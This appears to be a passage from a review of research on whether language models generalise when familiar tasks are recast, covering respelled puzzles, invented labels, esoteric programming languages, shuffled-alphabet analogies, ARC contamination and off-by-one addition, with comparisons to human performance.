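To separate knowledge of a language from memory of the puzzle, Khouja and colleagues tested some of the models on five problems from the 2025 contest before the problems appeared online. The models can't have memorised these problems, yet respelling lowered scores by a similar amount. The main advantage that respelling removes therefore seems to be knowledge of the language. That knowledge is a shortcut in this test, but users might well want a model to have it.

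Respelling keeps the grammar, the meanings and the steps of the solution the same. It doesn't keep the text equally easy to read. In a randomised trial, 172 people each tried either the original or the respelled version of one of six fairly easy problems, and the respelled versions lowered performance by 5.7%. On the same six problems, the models' average score fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but reasoning models lost only 5.8%, about the same as the people did. Unfamiliar spellings can also change how a model divides words into tokens, though forcing an older model to read one character at a time didn't improve its scores. (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *UNVEILING*, did find that marking the meaningful parts of words helped the better models on ordinary olympiad puzzles.)

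Results also varied between respellings of the same problem, and a few respellings even raised scores. The researchers therefore calculated a stricter score that takes each question's worst result over all its versions. GPT-5's score by this measure was 0.29. They read this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, but taking the worst of seven results lowers a score even when the variation is random. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each version correctly would get all seven right only

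0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

of the time. The comparison between 0.59 and 0.48 is better evidence that the original spelling helped.

### Altering the responses or the prompts

In the experiments above, the researchers disguised the questions and the answers together. Li and colleagues, whose definition of a task as a pair of distributions appeared earlier, changed one side at a time. In their notation, the re-encoded task has

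π′(p) = π(h⁻¹(p)) and ρ′(r | p) = ρ(g⁻¹(r) | h⁻¹(p))

where p is a prompt and r is a response. Setting h to do nothing alters only the responses, and setting g to do nothing alters only the prompts.

The model had to label two sets of reviews as positive or negative and sort a set of news items into four categories. The version with altered responses kept the texts in English but replaced the labels with fragments of dummy Latin, so "positive" became "por" and "negative" became "Ne". The prompt included solved examples but did not list the replacements. It is very unlikely that any web page sorts reviews into "por" and "Ne".

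LLaMA2-70B, a model from 2023, did little better than guessing with only a few examples. With 32, it scored above 80% on average and matched its performance with ordinary labels on two of the three datasets.

Li and colleagues then restored the ordinary labels and disguised the prompts instead, including headings like "Review" and "Sentiment". LLaMA2-70B scored near or below chance, even when the examples filled all the space available in its prompt. A simple logistic regression classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50%. Random guessing would average 41% over the three datasets. The classifier learns only which tokens go with which label and starts with no knowledge of English, so the disguise puts it at little disadvantage. Its score was low but above chance, which shows that the examples contained useful information that LLaMA2-70B failed to learn.

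The models' success with the invented labels is evidence that in-context learning involves more than picking out a task they had met in pretraining. But they learned nothing from the disguised prompts, which suggests that they don't learn new tasks from examples in the way that a general learning algorithm does.

The researchers propose that models combine tasks they can already do. To produce "por", a model could classify the review as usual and then convert "positive" into "por". Both steps start from familiar input. With disguised prompts, the model would first have to recover the English, which it has no ready-made way to do.

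If this is right, a model should do better with invented labels when the conversion step is easy for it. Li and colleagues tested the conversion by itself, using examples such as "positive" followed by "por". They did this for 500 random sets of labels and compared the results with accuracy on the full task. The correlations on the three datasets were statistically significant, at 0.34 to 0.42, but conversion accounts for only about 12% to 18% of the variation in accuracy.

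Familiar kinds of conversion should also be easier than random ones, and they were. The clearest case was a set of 14 category names from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries:

| Conversion | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| To a random token | 59.8 |
| To an antonym | 84.5 |
| To a related keyword | 93.3 |
| To a synonym | 95.8 |

Every conversion in the test had already appeared among the examples, so the model only had to look it up. A linear regression fitted to the same random pairs scored 99.9%. This is another sign that the model wasn't running an ordinary learning algorithm on its examples.

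The composition account still has to explain how a model can convert "positive" into something as arbitrary as "por". Li and colleagues point out that a chain of natural steps can produce a conversion that looks arbitrary. They moved from synonym to synonym to get from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or". The model learned these conversions with scores above 90%, though it generally did worse on longer chains. They call this explanation tentative because they couldn't show how to build any given random conversion out of natural ones.

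A more basic weakness of the comparison between responses and prompts is that the model has to learn much more from the examples when the prompts are disguised, even though the rule for judging reviews stays the same. The altered labels involve two or four replacements, each of which appears many times in 32 examples. Disguising the prompts replaces a large vocabulary, and a new review will contain words that don't appear in the examples. Decoding a disguised review and then judging it is also a composition, so the account depends on the model being unable to do the decoding. LLaMA2-70B's failure may show that there was too much to decode, and not that models can't learn new input symbols at all. Li and colleagues also tested only the LLaMA2 family, and they say that the results may not hold for larger models.

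A substitution cipher would make a cleaner test. The tester replaces some of the words in each prompt using a fixed table, so that, for example, "excellent" always becomes "harbour". For comparison, the tester makes a second version in which "excellent" becomes a different random word each time. The two versions look equally strange and keep the same number of original words. Only the first can be decoded from the examples, so a model that does better on it must be learning some of the replacements. Replacing more of the words would show how large a table the model can learn.

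### Programming in rarely used languages

Researchers can apply the same idea using existing programming languages, because anything that can be computed in Python can also be computed in many stranger languages. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which people designed as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a grid, and execution can move through it in four directions. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

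The researchers can't see what the models trained on, so they used public code as a guide. In May 2026 they counted the GitHub repositories tagged with each language. The table shows these counts beside the best score that any model achieved with any method.

| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
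| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

Python has about 340 times as many tagged repositories as Brainfuck and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. This is good evidence that the models were trained on far less code in these languages, but not that they were trained on none. Tags are optional, and a repository tagged "brainfuck" may contain a program that runs Brainfuck code but is written in another language. Sharma and Chopra add that developers have no commercial reason to train models on such languages. That was probably true before the benchmark was published, but developers now have a reason to train models to do well on it.

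Scarcity doesn't explain the differences in score among the five languages. Befunge-98 had the best score, though it has fewer repositories than Whitespace and less than a twentieth as many as Brainfuck. Shakespeare has the fewest and came third. The design of each language must matter a good deal.

The five models included GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contained documentation for the language and a description of the problem. A program passed only if it gave exactly the right output in all six tests. The models solved problems only in the easiest quarter, which includes tasks like adding two integers or reversing a string. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98.

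Three solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study by Michael Wang and others in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a terse language based on Python. Examples may help more when they connect the new notation to one the model already knows.

The examples in Sharma and Chopra's test solve problems that are also on the benchmark's list, such as printing "Hello World". If the researchers scored those problems too, a model could have earned 3 out of 80, or 3.75%, by copying the examples. Yet every model scored 0% on Whitespace with examples in the prompt. Either the scoring left these problems out, or the models couldn't copy a program made of invisible characters. In the second case, the 0% would be weak evidence of how well they can program in Whitespace.

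Feedback from running the program helped most. The model saw the input, expected output, actual output and any error message for each test, and could revise its program up to five times. This produced the 11.2% score. In another version, one model call planned the algorithm, a second translated the plan into the esoteric language and a third criticised failures. GPT-5.4 scored 8.8% in Befunge-98 this way, no better than with plain feedback. Since the same model solved every problem in Python, it presumably knew suitable algorithms but had trouble expressing them in the esoteric language.

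The errors support this explanation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs, but many of them did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, none of its programs were valid. The model kept adding visible characters, such as the marks chatbots usually put around code, even when the prompt forbade them.

These problems fit the formal definition of re-encoding only loosely. The description and the required behaviour of the program are the same in every language, and only the form of the answer changes. But the map g from Python programs to Brainfuck programs is a full translation, not a list of replacements, and it makes the answers much longer and harder to write. Adding two numbers takes one short line in Python, while a Brainfuck program has to read each number one character at a time, handle minus signs, do the arithmetic and turn the result back into characters. One of the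 researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, which shows that the tasks are possible, but there are no scores for ordinary programmers to compare with the models'.

Each response was limited to 32,000 tokens. If that included the model's reasoning, GPT-5.4 could have run out of space on the harder problems, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did at twice that limit when planning with random names. The models also couldn't use tools themselves and saw only the test results. An agent that could run code might write a Python program to translate simple instructions into Brainfuck, then solve the problems in a notation it knows. If the translator worked, the agent would score well without getting better at writing Brainfuck by hand.

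## What a change in score after recasting shows

GPT-4 added almost perfectly in base 10 but got only 38.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9. It is tempting to conclude that it had learned base-10 addition and not addition in general. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The recast form of the task is absent from the training data, or at least much rarer there than the ordinary form.
2. Unfamiliarity aside, the recast task is no harder than the original.
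3. The model understood the new conditions.
4. A solver with a general method would do equally well on both versions.

If all four conditions hold, a lower score on the recast version means that the model succeeded on the original at least partly because the task's original form was familiar. Otherwise, the drop may have another cause.

### Counting what a corpus could hold

For some recast tasks, a tester can establish novelty without seeing the training data. A substitution cipher assigns a replacement to each of the 26 letters, and there are 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ possible ciphers. Even if each token in a corpus of 33 trillion came from a different cipher, the corpus would cover fewer than one in ten trillion of them, so a cipher chosen at random is almost certainly absent.

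Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, applies similar reasoning to writing. It asks a model for a short text on a given topic that displays a given set of skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring. With 100 skills taken five at a time and 1,000 topics, the number of combinations is

C(100, 5) × 1,000 = 75,287,520 × 1,000 ≈ 75 billion

The researchers who designed Skill-Mix argued that GPT-4's reasonable performance with five skills suggested it was doing more than repeating its training text.

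This count is less decisive than the one for ciphers, because a corpus of 33 trillion tokens has room for about 440 tokens per combination, enough for a short text on each. Most of the combinations are probably still absent, since most writing doesn't combine five listed skills in a few sentences, but that is a judgement about what people write and doesn't follow from the count. Six skills would give about 1.2 trillion combinations, with room for only 28 tokens each.

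Counting arguments also depend on the tester choosing at random. Someone who makes up a cipher may well shift every letter by the same number of places, and there are only 25 such ciphers, all of which are probably on the web.

Even choosing a cipher at random shows only that this particular cipher is absent from the training data. Many web pages explain substitution ciphers and work through examples, so a model could learn a general method from them and apply it to a cipher that nobody has used before. Counting therefore establishes item novelty for the cipher and novelty of combination for Skill-Mix, but it can't establish task novelty for either.

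A model may have had some practice with the recast form of a task, even if that form is rarer than the original. This makes a high score harder to interpret than a fall. Unfamiliarity can still explain a fall, and any practice would have made the fall smaller. If the score stays high, practice on similar problems could be the reason.

### When a new format becomes familiar

A test can also become less novel after researchers publish it. Chollet's ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids, are an example. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in which every puzzle follows a different underlying logic. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on these puzzles, keeps the official test puzzles private. But ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original, which has been public since 2019.

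ARC Prize (2025) found what it considers strong evidence that at least one model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. The foundation's prompts present the grids as arrays of digits and mention neither ARC nor its colours. Yet in its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC uses for those digits. The foundation believes that such training data helps models solve the puzzles, though it can't tell how much, or whether developers included the material on purpose.

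Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't prevent this if they are similar enough to the public ones. The foundation calls the result "overfitting on knowledge". A model may still have to work out each puzzle, but it has already learned a lot about what ARC puzzles are like.

The foundation responded by changing the format to turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3, released in late March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. Those scores don't show how much the old format had helped models, because the games also require exploration and planning over many turns. Later models may do better.

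### Extra work

Recasting can make a task harder even for a model that doesn't rely on familiar forms. The model may read an ordinary word as one token but a respelled word as several fragments. It may also have to decode the problem before solving it. Both make the working longer, which leaves more room for error.

Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete a five-step problem

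0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

of the time. If decoding adds ten more steps, the figure falls to

0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74%

even though the model is just as good at each step as before.

One reply is that a general solver wouldn't need the extra steps, as Wu and colleagues argued about tunes in an unfamiliar key. This holds when the extra steps come from the solver's method. The sum 27 + 62 has two columns in either base, so a model that converts it to base 10 and back is adding steps the task doesn't require. The reply fails when the task itself is longer, as when a program has to be written in Brainfuck instead of Python.

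A tester could estimate the effect of length by giving the model longer problems in the ordinary form. If the model also gets 74% of ordinary fifteen-step problems right, length alone could explain its lower score on the recast problems.

### Very simple tasks in random languages

Another way to separate novelty from difficulty is to use a task so simple that difficulty is unlikely to explain a low score. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) did this with tiny artificial languages.

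Each language uses the letters a, b and c and is defined by a machine with three states. Each letter either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one. Some states are accepting, and a string belongs to the language if the machine ends in one of them.

For example, let a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and let the machine accept a string when its letters add up to a multiple of 3. After each letter, the machine outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The string "bcab" has running totals of 1, 3, 3 and 4, so with the outputs inserted it becomes "b0c1a1b0". If the next letter is c, the total is 6 and the next output is 1.

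In one test, the model was given 30 letters with the outputs for the first 29 and had to predict the last output. In the other, it was given 30 strings from a language and had to complete a new one. The researchers compared the models with n-gram rules, which use no information about the machines. For the first test, a 4-gram rule takes the last three characters, finds where the same three occurred earlier, and predicts whatever usually followed. If it finds no match, it tries fewer characters.

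The table shows some of the results. For each model, it gives the result from the better of two prompts that did not explain where the strings came from.

| Method | Predicting the output (%) | Completing a string (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every possible machine | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| 6-gram rule | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| 4-gram rule | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.8 |
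| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Always the commoner output, or a random string | 68.9 | 53.3 |

No language model in the study matched the 4-gram rule on either test. Awkward tokenisation doesn't seem to be the reason, since separating the letters with commas lowered accuracy in the string-completion test. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages but not a general theory of language.

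Their results with more informative prompts complicate this conclusion. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the sequence, GPT-5's score at predicting outputs rose to 96.7%, about the same as the score from checking every machine. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 74.7% to 92.4% when the prompt described the machine as a house with three rooms and red or green walls. These models could evidently solve the problem once they were told what kind of problem it was. Explanations helped less with completing strings, where GPT-5 reached 87.5% with the story about the house but only 66.0% with the technical description.

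It is also unclear how much novelty contributed to the low scores. There are only 78,786 of these languages, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge is too few for a counting argument. The study has no familiar task of equal difficulty for comparison. The closest is the language based on multiples of 3, which is better known than most. The two language models that the researchers examined on it scored below their own averages, as did the 6-gram rule, so difficulty seems to have mattered more than familiarity in that case.

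### Letter strings in altered alphabets

GPT-5's improvement also shows that it is hard to tell whether a model has understood a task. Comprehension checks, such as asking which number follows 18 in base 9, detect some misunderstandings, but a model may pass one and still be unable to use what it has understood. This problem is central to a dispute about analogies between strings of letters.

If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people answer "ijkm". In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

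Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have trained on such puzzles, which several web pages discuss. They made new ones with a shuffled alphabet that begins

xylkwbfztnjrqah

and they changed the size of the step from one letter to two. In this alphabet b is two places after k, so "xylk" changes to "xylb". By the same rule, "tnjr" changes to "tnja".

GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students still scored high. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two types, which involve removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Hodel and West point out that these two need only the letters already in the string, whereas the other four require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

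Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced it with a list of symbols. They recruited 263 people for comparison. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols.

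To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter came next or before in the altered alphabet. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when letters had moved, and every time when they had not. The researchers concluded that misunderstanding the alphabet was not the main problem.

The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, disagreed in a 2025 reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet adds a separate task, because a solver has to count positions in a list to see how far apart two letters are, and language models were known to count badly. When they asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in the shuffled alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time. The intervals ranged from −2 to 2, so a random guess within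 that range would have done better.

They then let GPT-4 write and run code, and its score rose from 21.7% to about the human level. The same system scored 22.5% when told not to use code. Reasoning step by step in words also helped, but not enough to match people.

Without being told what the code should do, GPT-4 typically used it to replace letters with their positions. With positions counted from 0, "bfzt" becomes 5, 6, 7, 8 and "bfzn" becomes 5, 6, 7, 9. "pdic" becomes 20, 21, 22, 23, so the same change raises its last number to 24, which gives "pdis".

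Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), an earlier version of the reply, breaks down GPT-4's results on 120 puzzles that it attempted with code. GPT-4 solved 70 of them. It solved 19 of the 20 in which the last letter had to move forward, but only 6 of the 20 in which it had to sort the letters. It solved none of the 20 in which it had to replace one wrong letter in a sequence.

Some of these errors are defensible because they follow another rule that fits the example. If "xklyw" changes to "xylkw", the intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. For "hrqaj", sorting gives "jrqah" and swapping gives "haqrj". In this version of the experiment, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

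The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 might have trained on Hodel and West's published puzzles. GPT-4 with code did almost as well on a new shuffled alphabet. An older version, whose training data ended before the puzzles came out, did about as badly without code as the newer one. Training on the published puzzles therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-4's success.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the new order. This seems right for the simplest puzzles. To find what follows t, a solver can look for t in the list and read the letter after it. GPT-4 could do this when asked directly.

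The code experiment is still good evidence that handling the list was a large part of GPT-4's difficulty. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the code both removed the need to search the list and turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about runs of numbers, so the critics could also have predicted a higher score. A more informative experiment would give the model a table of each letter's neighbours, with no numbers. That would make the searching easy but leave the order of the letters unfamiliar.

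Some of the critics' own results also suggest a narrower problem than an inability to reason by analogy. GPT-3 could still remove repeated letters when the alphabet was shuffled. Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with a missing entry to fill in. It scored 81.0% with digits and 79.2% with symbols in their place, although the symbol version left out puzzles that depend on numerical order. The models seem to have had trouble using an order they had just been given. Whether that is a failure of analogy depends partly on how much of the task one counts as analogy. None of these studies tested a model trained to reason at length, so they don't show whether current models have the same trouble.

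### How people do on unfamiliar versions

Practice improves anyone's performance, so a solver with a general method might still do worse on an unfamiliar version of a task. Testing people can show how much worse.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter-string puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four language models. All of them were given the same five kinds of puzzle in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

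| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children's results are the most useful. Adults might do equally well on all three versions just because they find the puzzles easy, but the children got a third of the puzzles wrong and still did no worse with symbols. GPT-4o scored well above the children in the Latin alphabet but well below them with symbols.

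The people may have improved with practice, since they saw the same kinds of puzzle in each alphabet. The models had a similar opportunity, because each prompt included the earlier puzzles and their answers. A more serious difference is that the people could think before they answered, while the researchers limited the models to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to write out their reasoning.

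When each rule was tested separately, the results fit the narrower explanation of the models' difficulty. The models had no trouble repeating letters in any alphabet, but did badly with symbols when they had to find the previous one or the one two places ahead. However, when asked directly, Claude 3.5 could identify neighbouring symbols about as well as neighbouring Latin letters, so an inability to identify the symbols' order can't fully explain its lower score on the puzzles.

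People sometimes do worse on unfamiliar versions. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, they did worse when the step was two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did much worse with symbols once the puzzles added a complication, such as doubled letters or reversed order. People's scores also fell by 5.7% when the olympiad problems were respelled.

Requiring a general solver to lose nothing is therefore too strict. It is fairer to compare the model's loss with people's:

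D = (M_original − M_recast) − (H_original − H_recast)

where M is the model's score and H is the average human score. For GPT-4o and adults, going from Latin letters to symbols gives

D = (85 − 48) − (88 − 89) = 38 points

On the respelled olympiad problems, the reasoning models lost about as much as people did, so D would be close to zero.

This comparison assumes that recasting adds the same difficulty for people and models, which may be false. For example, a person sees each symbol separately, whereas a model may receive several as one token. People can also look back at an alphabet on the screen as often as they like. Letting models reason before they answer makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove these differences.

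Human scores don't establish how high a model must score to count as reasoning. Hodel and West note that adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude from this that children can't reason about new problems. They used their human results mainly to confirm that the altered puzzles were reasonable, and the results are good evidence that the change didn't make the puzzles much harder for everyone.

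### When the score doesn't change

A lower score after recasting suggests that the model relied on the task's familiar form. An unchanged score is only limited evidence that the model has a general method, because a model can cope with one change and fail after a different one.

When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in their grid puzzles with symbols, GPT-4's score fell by less than two points. But the missing entry in the original puzzles was always in the bottom right corner, and when they put it in a random position, the score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. People scored 71.5% on the original version and 77.1% with the missing entry moved. GPT-4 identified the position of the missing entry in all nine comprehension checks, so it seems to have understood the new layout.

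GPT-4's performance on these grids depended on the position of the gap, a feature of the format that has nothing to do with the symbols. A tester who had changed only the digits would have missed this and had good reason to think that GPT-4 solved the grids in a general way. The position may matter because models are trained to predict what comes next in a text, and a missing last entry is the next thing in the text. Filling a gap in the middle requires using entries that come after it.

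Scores can also stay the same because the test isn't sensitive enough. If a model gets everything right in both versions, the problems may be too easy to show a difference. Problems that have the same answer under the old and new rules can also hide a difference. Wu and colleagues excluded such problems from their arithmetic test.

### Translating the task back

A high score on a recast task may also come from turning it back into the familiar one, as GPT-4 did with code. Models can also do this internally. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied this with "off-by-one addition". The prompt contains examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and the model must then complete 3 + 3, for which the correct answer under the pattern is 7.

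All six models in the study could do this to some extent, and they improved with more examples. The researchers then examined Gemma 2 9B, which got 86% of single-digit problems right after 16 examples. They replaced the output of six of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, with what those heads produce during ordinary addition. The model then gave the ordinary sum every time, so its accuracy at off-by-one addition fell to zero. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

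The model appears to work out the ordinary sum first and then add one, with those six heads supplying much of the correction. The correction is not specific to one puzzle, since the same heads also contributed when the model shifted letters in a cipher, moved multiple-choice answers along by one letter, and added in base 8.

For base 8, a correction of this kind has to depend on the digits:

| Sum | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Correction needed |
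|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | None |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | Add 2 to the units |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | Change both digits |

Gemma 2 mostly failed to make these corrections, even with 32 examples in the prompt. It correctly left the answer alone in 93% of the sums that needed no change. It made the right correction in only 14% of those like 25 + 16 and 16% of those like 13 + 35. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, it would score

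(93 + 14 + 16) / 3 = 41%

which might look like partial knowledge of base 8. Most of the correct answers would come from ordinary addition.

A faulty translation can even produce a perfect score on a badly chosen test. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that models may treat base-8 addition as ordinary addition plus 22. This works for 47 + 56, where the ordinary sum is 103 and the base-8 answer is 125, but for 25 + 16 it gives 63 instead of 43. A tester who used only sums like the first could not tell this shortcut from real base-8 addition.

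By contrast, converting to base 10 and back is a correct translation. It works for every base-9 sum, and it would be odd to say that someone who used it hadn't really added in base 9. Webb and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-4's use of code, arguing that people also solve unfamiliar problems by relating them to familiar ones, and that this is the basic role of analogy in problem solving. Stevenson and colleagues reply that children don't solve letter strings by writing code. That is a good reason not to treat the model as a guide to how children think, but it doesn't make the model's answers less correct.

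Translation should therefore count as solving the new task if it works across the whole range of inputs and the model found it without help. If the tester supplies the translation, the model has shown only that it can follow instructions and do the familiar task. If the model uses a tool, the result shows what the model and the tool can do together. For example, GPT-4 could use code to solve many of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, most of which it could not solve alone.

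When a model solves a new task by translating it into a familiar one, its success is still evidence that it can connect the two and solve the new task by combining what it already knows. For many purposes that ability is enough. A firm that keeps its accounts in an unusual notation can let the model convert them to a standard one first, as long as the conversion is reliable.

A high score on a re-encoded task doesn't show that a model can learn a task with no familiar equivalent, because every re-encoded task has an exact translation by design and the model may have used it. Some changed-rule variants test this better. For example, chess with the starting squares of the knights and bishops swapped can't be turned into ordinary chess by renaming the pieces, because the pieces keep their usual moves. To judge openings in this variant reliably, a model would have to work out the consequences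 of the new setup, though it could still use what it has learned about how each piece moves.
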